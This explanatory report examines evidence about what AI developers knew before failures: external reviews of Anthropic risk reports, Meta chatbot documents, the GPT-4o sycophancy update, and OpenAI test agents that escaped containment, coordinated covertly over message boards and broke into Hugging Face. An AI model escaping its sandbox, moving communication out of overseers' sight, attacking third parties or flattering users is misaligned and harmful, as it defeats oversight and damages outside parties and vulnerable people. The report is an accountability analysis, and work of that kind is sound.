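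A better check is for someone outside the company to compare the document with non-public material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about the February report for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

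METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some low-severity misaligned behaviors that the company's alignment assessment had not caught. It suspected there were others. The assessment left out the behaviors METR noted because it had failed to detect them, so their absence doesn't imply that anyone hid them.

Reviewers can also check redactions. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the redacted text from its pilot risk report and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but they knew that METR, an outside organization, had seen them.

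For the August 2026 report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but did not, according to thezvi. Anthropic instead asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, whether the draft gave a false picture of what the company knew, left things out or redacted too much, and the model took 24 minutes to review it. The Next Web reports that the model could read the company's code, internal files and staff conversations on Slack.

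The reviewer, a Claude model, began by pointing out its conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism the report relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about alignment, although it could have published a more abstract description. Anthropic printed the review, called the criticisms fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

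The review is useful evidence because its criticisms go against the interests of the company that published them and reveal that the internal record was worse in places than the report suggested. They also show that Anthropic knew about an incident and disclosed that it existed, but withheld the details.

But the review is a weak independent check. Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose the question, decided what the reviewer could read and controlled whether anyone else saw the answer. A human auditor working under those conditions would not count as independent either. If the model shares Anthropic's assumptions about which risks matter, it will tend to overlook the same things as the people who wrote the report. It could also search only written records, so it would have missed a warning given only in a meeting.

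There is some evidence that Claude models don't simply favor other Claude models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test in which models graded transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. Mythos Preview's bias was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. But that was an earlier model, and a model that grades another Claude's work fairly may still be biased about Anthropic's account of itself.

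Mythos 5 was also reviewing a report about mistakes in its own training. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize a model for the reasoning it writes before answering, because the model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic estimated, in passages quoted by thezvi, that it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to the reward process in 2.7% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Reading the model's reasoning is therefore a less reliable way to check whether its review was honest.

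An outside auditor with the same access would be a stronger check, especially if the auditor could choose which records to open and could publish without Anthropic's approval. The auditor could use an AI model, preferably from another company, to search the files, and then interview the people who wrote them.

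## Reading internal records and warnings

Few outsiders ever get full access to an AI company's internal records, which usually reach the public in pieces through lawsuits, leaks, employees, official inquiries, or researchers invited by the company. A single email can prove that someone knew about a flaw, which a system card often cannot. But someone chose that email from thousands, so an investigator should find out who chose it and what they left out.

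### How records get out

In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, including ones that a company would never volunteer. The public sees only the few that lawyers attach to a filing or show in court. A plaintiff's lawyers choose the most damaging ones, the company can ask the judge to seal others, and a settlement can end the case before anyone reads the rest. The documents that become public are nearly always genuine, but readers can't infer much from them about what else is in the company's files.

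Leaks go through two rounds of selection. An employee picks a document worth the risk of copying, and a journalist picks the passages to print. Readers often see a striking passage without seeing how anyone replied to it.

Employees who talk to reporters can explain what a document meant and who was in the room, but people who think their employer behaved well have little reason to call. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people say staff raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. This was their impression, and the executives who attended the meetings may remember them differently. The story also describes former employees who were not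 surprised to hear, in October 2026, that OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive conference room. They may have expected something like it, but people tend to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it (hindsight bias), so an email from 2022 would be better evidence of what they expected.

A subpoena can force a company to hand over every message on a subject, including dull or exculpatory ones that a leaker would leave out. But officials are looking for violations of particular laws, and much of what they collect stays confidential unless they sue or publish a report. An inquiry can also change what people write. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general was asking OpenAI for documents about its activities, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging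 Face a month later. Staff who wrote about a flaw after the document request may have chosen their words carefully in case prosecutors read them.

Investigators the company invites can see raw data that other outsiders don't get, and they usually understand it better than a court or a newspaper would. In return, the company often decides which period they look at, which questions they answer and what they may publish.

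An investigator should look for facts that appear in records released through different routes. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to pick records that embarrass the company, while the company's own postmortem has the opposite bias. An awkward fact is hard to dismiss if it appears both in the postmortem and in records from a leak or lawsuit.

### Checking a warning

Suppose a newspaper prints an AI company's internal message that reads "We are going to regret shipping this." To find out whether the message proves that the company knew, an investigator needs to check when it was written, who wrote it, who received it, how specific it was, what reply it got, and what is missing from the file.

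An internal message about a behavior is a warning if the author sent it a week before release, but a message sent the day after the first complaints is a reaction and doesn't show what anyone knew at launch. Computer logs cause similar confusion because an entry shows when the model did something, while the investigator needs to know when a person read about it.

The same internal warning suggests specific knowledge if its author has read 500 transcripts of the model misbehaving, but very little if its author works in sales and heard a rumor.

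A message to a friend on the same team shows what one or two people thought, while a message to the head of product might show what a decision maker knew. The channel also matters. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a serious bug through OpenAI's official program. The report languished there and reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, according to the New York Times story that DT Next carried. Someone who found only the original submission in the file might think those engineers had known about the bug for longer than they had.

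In the imaginary message, "this" could refer to the model's flattery or its price. A good way to judge how specific a warning was is to ask what the recipient would have had to do about it. A manager can respond to "We need more testers" by hiring some, without learning anything new about the model, but a manager who reads "It invents clauses in long contracts" has to decide what to do about that model.

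A reply proves that the recipient read at least some of the message. A reply such as "Known issue, fix lands Thursday" would also show that the company knew about the flaw and expected to fix it. Silence is harder to interpret, because the recipient may have ignored the message, never opened it, or discussed it with the sender in person.

Finally, the message may be a reply to an unpublished one, or refer to a spreadsheet that would explain what "this" was. The investigator should also ask for warnings that proved wrong. If one person had predicted disaster before each of the last eight releases and all eight went well, executives had some reason to discount the ninth prediction.

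### Two internal documents from Meta

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable. It permitted romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages allowing such conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked.

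The document shows that the behavior was anticipated, because someone had written it down and classed it as acceptable. But the document isn't a warning. It contains no reports of what chatbots had actually done, so it doesn't show that Meta had measured how often its chatbots behaved this way.

The written approval is much stronger evidence than a worried tester's email, because it shows that several departments had accepted the standards. The people who approved more than 200 pages may still not have read every example, which is roughly what Meta implied with the word "erroneous". Earlier drafts with the reviewers' comments would help settle this. If a reviewer questioned the passage and Meta then decided to keep it, Meta's explanation would be very hard to believe.

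In February 2026, news outlets reported on court documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The documents described a chatbot that had failed the company's internal child-safety tests. Meta replied that, because of the test results, it had not released the product.

These documents show specific knowledge, since Meta had tested this chatbot and recorded the failures. If Meta's account is right, the company found the flaw by testing for it and then kept the product from the public, so the documents are not evidence of optimism or of an accepted risk. Meta also withheld the finding, but not disclosing a flaw is less serious when nobody can use the product than when it is on sale.

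Meta's account needs checking, because companies cancel products for many reasons and citing child safety makes a company look good. The best evidence would be a record of the decision, dated soon after the tests, that cites the results. An investigator would also check whether Meta later released another chatbot built on the same model. If it did, the failed tests would count as specific knowledge about a close predecessor, and Meta would have to show what it had changed.

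Even together, the two documents do not prove that Meta knew its chatbots were unsafe for children and released them anyway. The standards show what Meta approved but include no measurements, and the test results in the court documents are for something that Meta says it never released. To prove this, a critic would need pre-release test results for a chatbot that the public could later use.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

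In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. It ran them as agents, which could take actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. On August 26, OpenAI published a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

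The table's dates come mainly from those two documents. The flaw is that agents communicated with one another and reached the internet without permission.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or decided | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The team had specific knowledge. OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone. For the leaders, this was an unheeded signal |
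| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using a message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | The responders had specific knowledge of the message board. For the leaders, this was another unheeded signal |
| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, found that an intruder had taken over an internal system, repaired it and restarted the tests | The leaders of the response knew about the takeover. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to them |
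| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which locked them out on July 13 | Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder. No published record shows that anyone at OpenAI knew |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI knew about the breach but apparently not that its agents were responsible |
| July 19 to 21 | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents on July 19. It connected them to the breach and told Hugging Face on July 20, and told the public on July 21 | OpenAI's responders knew from July 20, and the public from July 21 |
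| August 26 | OpenAI published its two documents, and outside investigators published theirs | The public could now read that staff had noticed signs in May and June |

The dates from July 16 onward are the easiest to confirm, because Hugging Face was involved and OpenAI made its first announcement at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same sequence. The public has only OpenAI's later account of what its staff knew before the breach, and the emails, tickets and chat messages behind that account remain private.

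The June 27 alert is the most damaging entry. According to OpenAI's published technical report, responders had worked out by then that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling a new incident on the same internal system did not know the board existed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the June responders filed a ticket, who read it, or whether the July team searched for earlier alerts.

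It is also unclear who made the decision on June 27. The on-call staff "advised" that the test could continue, which implies that they were advising someone. If they had the authority to stop it, the decision was theirs, and they accepted the risk as they understood it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, so its staff may not have been sure who could at the time. The advice may also have an innocent explanation, since an alert about apparent hacking is easy to dismiss when a company is testing how well its models can hack.

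Some of the dates in OpenAI's documents are earlier than any in the table. For example, the technical report traces the first message between agents to May 12 and describes agents already active on Hugging Face on May 26, in unrelated work. OpenAI reconstructed most of this after the breach. The dates show when the behavior began, but the earliest published sign that a person had noticed the message board is the late May observation.

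Readers could also reach different answers depending on which part of the August documents they read. The summary's sixteen-entry timeline omits both the late May observation and the June 27 alert, so the first detection it lists is the one on July 19. The text below the timeline describes what the team saw in May, but only the technical report covers the June alert and the advice to keep going.

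OpenAI also conceded more in the summary than in the technical report. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that a faster response was possible. In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", acknowledging that the company fell short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune both quoted the milder wording.

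Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. That summary is fair to the company as a whole, but the people who missed a sign were not the ones who failed to act on one. The responders on June 27 noticed the sign and judged that it did not require stopping the test. The leaders on July 5, if OpenAI is right, did not understand that there was a sign to act on.

### The employees' emails about monitoring

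About a month after OpenAI published this account, the New York Times reported on the two employees who had emailed top executives about weak monitoring months before the breach. OpenAI had written that its response leaders did not grasp the earlier signs, while the Times described executives who had rejected a warning. Both accounts could be true, since they are about different things.

According to the Times story in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security protocols followed.

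The reply is the strongest part of this evidence because it shows that the executives read the warning and understood it well enough to give a reason for not acting on it. The date is the weakest part, since "months before" could mean the emails were sent before or after the late May observation. The Times does not name the senders or recipients. It also doesn't quote the emails, so readers can't tell whether they mentioned anything a model had actually done.

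The reporters saw the emails, but they had only the employees' word that nothing changed afterwards. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The story contains no denial that the emails exist. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

As the Times describes them, the emails were a general warning that the tests lacked monitoring, and an executive could have read them without learning that agents were leaving messages for one another or reaching the internet. On the earlier scales, the executives knew about and accepted the gap in monitoring, but not the agents' behavior. OpenAI's statement about the July 5 leaders can therefore be true even if the Times story is entirely accurate.

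OpenAI acknowledged in August that its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, had not been running on the tests involved in the breach. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This suggests the employees were right, but the estimate may overstate their case. By August, OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and the version available in the spring might have missed the same activity.

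On this evidence, rejecting the warning was also not willful blindness, because nothing in the story suggests that the executives avoided monitoring to keep from finding out what the agents were doing. Hurrying to release a product on time is a more ordinary motive. An email that read "Better not to look until after launch" would suggest willful blindness.

The older warnings that Reuters described are less closely related to the breach. Those employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information out of OpenAI, whereas in July OpenAI's own agents got out and attacked someone else. A company that neglected one kind of security may well have neglected the other, but a warning about theft by outsiders is not evidence that anyone foresaw what the agents would do.

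An unnamed OpenAI staffer told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", according to a letter to the company from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026). If the staffer meant that agents had repeatedly left their tests, more people may have had specific knowledge than OpenAI's account suggests. But "related incidents" could also mean models cheating on tests, which OpenAI has studied for a decade. Without a date and an example, the remark is weak evidence of wider knowledge.

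These sources don't identify the people whose knowledge matters most. OpenAI's statement covers the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July 5 incident, but not whoever managed the team that saw the behavior in May. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The Times did not say who received the emails, and OpenAI did not say which leaders missed the signs, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the same people were in both groups. If so, they already knew on July 5 that the tests had little monitoring, which gave them a particular reason to ask what else had been missed.

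### What METR and Redwood could check

Outside investigators have not confirmed OpenAI's account of who knew what, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question. On July 29, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research agreed to study how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out of this work and was released on the same day as OpenAI's documents.

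OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which left out the observation in late May and the detection on July 19. The June 27 alert and the July 5 response fell within the period, but all seven agreed questions were about the models, their instructions, their actions and the test, not about what OpenAI's staff had noticed or decided. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

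The investigators had good access to the agents' activity during the week of the breach. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. According to the account of the method on Redwood Research's site, the final collection probably covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board between July 7 and July 13. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

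The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

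OpenAI also had some control over the published text. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, of which they used about $400,000 worth. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgment calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

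Blumenthal's letter, citing the Times, says that OpenAI "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed only a single week of data. The investigators did read roughly a week of data, though the agreed period was longer. "Dictated" is too strong, since six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested only the seventh. It also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. Still, METR had wanted a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation would also trace the behavior back to training and judge the developer's planned fixes, and could take weeks or months.

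### What officials have asked for since

By August 4, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that it protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct, and that it stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The demand to preserve records makes it more likely that the messages from June 27 will still exist when someone can read them, though it doesn't give anyone access.

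Investigators should read official documents as critically as company ones. According to the Pennsylvania announcement, OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the breach was for internal research and was never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, played a smaller part. Someone who relied on the announcement might accuse OpenAI of launching a product it knew was dangerous, when the decisions in question were about whether to continue a test.

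Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, according to Axios. California opened a formal investigation in September and had issued a subpoena by October 1. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, so the subpoena may cover more than the weeks that METR and Redwood examined. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, a senior agency official confirmed in Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

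Blumenthal came closest to asking who knew what in his letter of September 9. He requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, and when it had learned that its agents were using other websites, including a German wiki, to coordinate. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body overseeing safety, had heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

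The question about the committee may be the most useful, because a proper answer would include a date and identify who was told. Blumenthal asked for replies by September 24, but a senator's letter does not compel a company to answer. The state subpoenas are legally binding, though the public may not see the results unless a case reaches court.

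## Comparing the developer's explanation with other accounts

Until subpoenaed records become public, the fullest account of a flaw is usually the developer's own postmortem. An investigator can learn a good deal from it by asking how much the company hurt itself by publishing each sentence, and then comparing the postmortem with accounts from people with other interests.

### Who gains from each explanation

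Saying "we did not know" helps a company accused of selling something it knew was harmful, but it also suggests that the company tests its products badly, which worries customers and regulators. Saying "we were on top of it" reassures them but gives a plaintiff's lawyer evidence that the company knew. A company under pressure from several of these groups may make both claims. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy and OpenAI compares the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement" with its later admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy. If the promise was sincere, OpenAI was too optimistic about its own testing.

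Companies rarely invent facts that embarrass them, so an admission that damages the company deserves more weight than a claim that helps it. How damaging an admission is depends on the accusation. A company accused of ignoring its own staff would much rather look careless, so saying "Our tests were too narrow" helps its defense even though it admits a fault. "Our staff had doubts and we went ahead" supports the accusation directly, so it is easier to believe.

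A developer's denial can be true without answering the main accusation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. The company blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Only "unforeseeable" concerns what OpenAI knew, and because of the "and/or", OpenAI could defend the sentence even if it had foreseen such use. In a separate statement about the case, OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted their son's chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. That objection may be fair, but it concerns what Adam and ChatGPT wrote to each other, not what OpenAI knew beforehand.

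Another example comes from a 2026 lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o coached her to stop taking her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model the company had since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew that model from its consumer app the day after she died. The spokesman's reply is accurate, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew while she was using the model.

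It helps to write down the accusation, cross out whatever the denial actually rejects, and see what remains.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT had started telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

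By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its postmortem of May 2, OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model toward agreement. OpenAI believed the changes together had also weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

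OpenAI also described what it had seen before the launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation specifically for sycophancy to compare with their impressions. It considered holding the update back over these concerns, but launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

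OpenAI had already published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. In it, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Anyone who read only this explanation would have had no reason to think that anybody at OpenAI had noticed a problem before launch. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed that testers had had doubts and that it had decided to launch anyway.

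OpenAI as a company must have known about the doubts, since by its own account it weighed them before launching. Whoever wrote the first explanation may not have known about them, or may have left them out. Either way, the later explanation is more credible on this point because it makes OpenAI look worse. When a developer publishes more than one explanation, the facts added in later versions are worth checking first.

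### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a much longer account published by The New York Times in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

According to the story, engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI.

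The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then carried out the "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

These sources have interests too. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and in July 2026 it joined other news organizations in asking a judge to sanction the company for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A member of Model Behavior looks better if the team spotted the flaw, and everyone the reporters interviewed about HH after its release knew how badly it had gone. But three people confirmed that the channel existed, and OpenAI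 could easily disprove that detail if it were false.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts agree on most of what happened. In both, the measurements looked good, some testers were uneasy, and the company trusted the measurements. OpenAI admitted that it launched despite its testers' doubts, so critics don't need anonymous sources to show this.

OpenAI and the employees appear to contradict each other about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", but the employees said that the team doing that testing had a channel for discussing sycophancy.

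Both statements can be true. The order of events in the Times's account implies that the channel existed before the launch, but the Times does not give a date. If the team created it on April 26, the statements don't conflict. If the team created it earlier, the testers may have discussed sycophancy there without using the word in the feedback they submitted. OpenAI's denial allows for this because it is limited by the words "explicitly" and "as part of."

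The testers may also have reported the flaw under another name. OpenAI explained that some of them were "more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style", and a team responsible for tone would naturally describe excessive praise that way. If the testers wrote that the model gushed over everything users said, they reported sycophancy even if they didn't use the word, and OpenAI's sentence would be true but misleading.

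The accounts would directly conflict if, before April 24, someone testing HH had written in the channel that it was sycophantic and reported this as a test result. Even then, the decision makers might not have seen the message, and the Times doesn't report who belonged to the channel. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

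The accounts also differ in emphasis. "Slightly off" is milder than the complaint the Times described, and OpenAI had a reason to play down the doubts, while the team had a reason to play them up. OpenAI wrote that trial users liked the model, and the employees added that those users came back more often. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, so it didn't conceal that it tracked usage, but its explanation of the decision mentioned only the more flattering finding, that users liked the model.

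OpenAI presented the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. If a handful of candidates really had passed the main evaluations, the company might also have been able to release a different one. That would make the decision harder to defend, because OpenAI could have acted on the testers' concerns and still released an update.

Retellings of the Times story make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release". In the Times, the team says that HH felt off, which isn't quite a recommendation to stop the launch. In a later article, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, The Decoder wrote that the team had warned specifically about sycophancy and that management had overridden it. OpenAI's postmortem supports the claim that someone overrode the testers, but neither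 it nor the Times story establishes that the decision makers heard the word "sycophancy". An investigator should therefore quote the earliest version of a claim.

### What OpenAI knew before April

The testers' unease was only the last of several signs. The table classifies each one on the two scales for knowledge and action.

| Sign or decision | State of knowledge | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
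| 2020: an employee found that an older model sometimes gave harmful answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts | Specific knowledge of that flaw in that model. For flattery in GPT-4o, category knowledge at most | The Times reports no fix for those answers |
| Before the update: staff discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and OpenAI published a rule against it | Expected, but not measured for launch, so unexamined | Disclosed the type of flaw, but did not warn that the update might have it |
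| March 2025: strange emails from users reached the chief executive | Unheeded signal | Asked staff to look into them |
| April 2025: OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | Unexamined | Accepted the gap if the decision makers knew of it, and disclosed it on May 2 |
| April 2025: testers were uneasy about HH | Unheeded signal on OpenAI's account. Known if the decision makers understood that HH flattered users | Accepted the flaw only if they knew of it. Withheld the testers' doubts until May 2 |
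| Late April 2025: OpenAI went back to the March version | Known, on the Times account | Accepted the flaw and disclosed it in part |

The 2020 warnings came before ChatGPT. Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users had fallen in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people were relying on the technology when their mental health was poor. When she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

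Employees argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, but the ban did not address the answers Krueger had found.

Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests support this for harm to vulnerable people in general, but they don't show that anyone in 2020 foresaw that training a model on users' ratings would lead it to flatter hundreds of millions of them. She came closer to describing this when she said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, but the Times quotes her from an interview years after the tests. The memos from 2020 would show whether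 she or anyone else wrote down this risk at the time.

Her account also makes one passage in OpenAI's postmortem look incomplete. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". Such use may well have grown, but someone who read only the postmortem would think the concern itself was new, when employees had been arguing about it five years earlier.

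OpenAI was also studying the subject by the fall of 2024, when its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't prove that heavy use caused them, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness", because OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before. OpenAI admitted in the postmortem that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, so some of its researchers were studying risks that nobody checked before a release.

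The strongest evidence that OpenAI expected sycophancy is in the same sentence of the postmortem as the denial. OpenAI wrote that it had "had discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while". Because these discussions were about GPT-4o in particular, they show more than a general awareness that chatbots flatter people. They mean the flaw can't be called unanticipated, but they don't show that anyone had observed it in HH.

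OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. The rule is good evidence that OpenAI knew sycophancy could happen and some evidence that it did not want it, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI made its model sycophantic on purpose. But the rule also makes OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test harder to excuse. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had started work on its own but not finished it, so at least some employees knew it was needed.

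The emails in March came from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said they had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The emails don't contradict Krueger, who had found a different flaw in a different model, but they show that a sign of trouble reached the top of the company weeks before the update. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so the company did not see how common such exchanges were. OpenAI did not mention the emails in either of its explanations.

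### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI presented the rollback as the solution, telling users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". According to the Times, that version, known internally as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X after HH came out that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying".

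OpenAI's statement is consistent with this, because a version can be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. But a user reading it would reasonably have thought the problem was over. Altman's post is more informative, and more believable because he was criticizing his own product. Even so, a user would have had to work out that "the last couple of" updates included the one OpenAI was bringing back.

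The Times also reports that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If that is right, the company weighed a known flaw against these benefits and accepted it. This is a much clearer case of accepted risk than the launch of HH, although HH attracted far more attention.

The rollback doesn't count as a fix either, because OpenAI reported no retest of the restored version. The company was still adding sycophancy tests to its launch process when it published the postmortem.

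### What the lawsuits have added

Plaintiffs in 2026 have made broad claims about what OpenAI knew but added little about the April update. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users. It relies on press reports and OpenAI's own statements, and cites no new internal record from before the update. It alleges everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means the state's lawyers believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand.

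Much of the Florida complaint is about other events. The lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week in 2024 to launch it a day before Google's new model. If true, this is evidence that OpenAI was willing to rush a launch, but it is not direct evidence of whether anyone had noticed flattery in a version the company made a year later.

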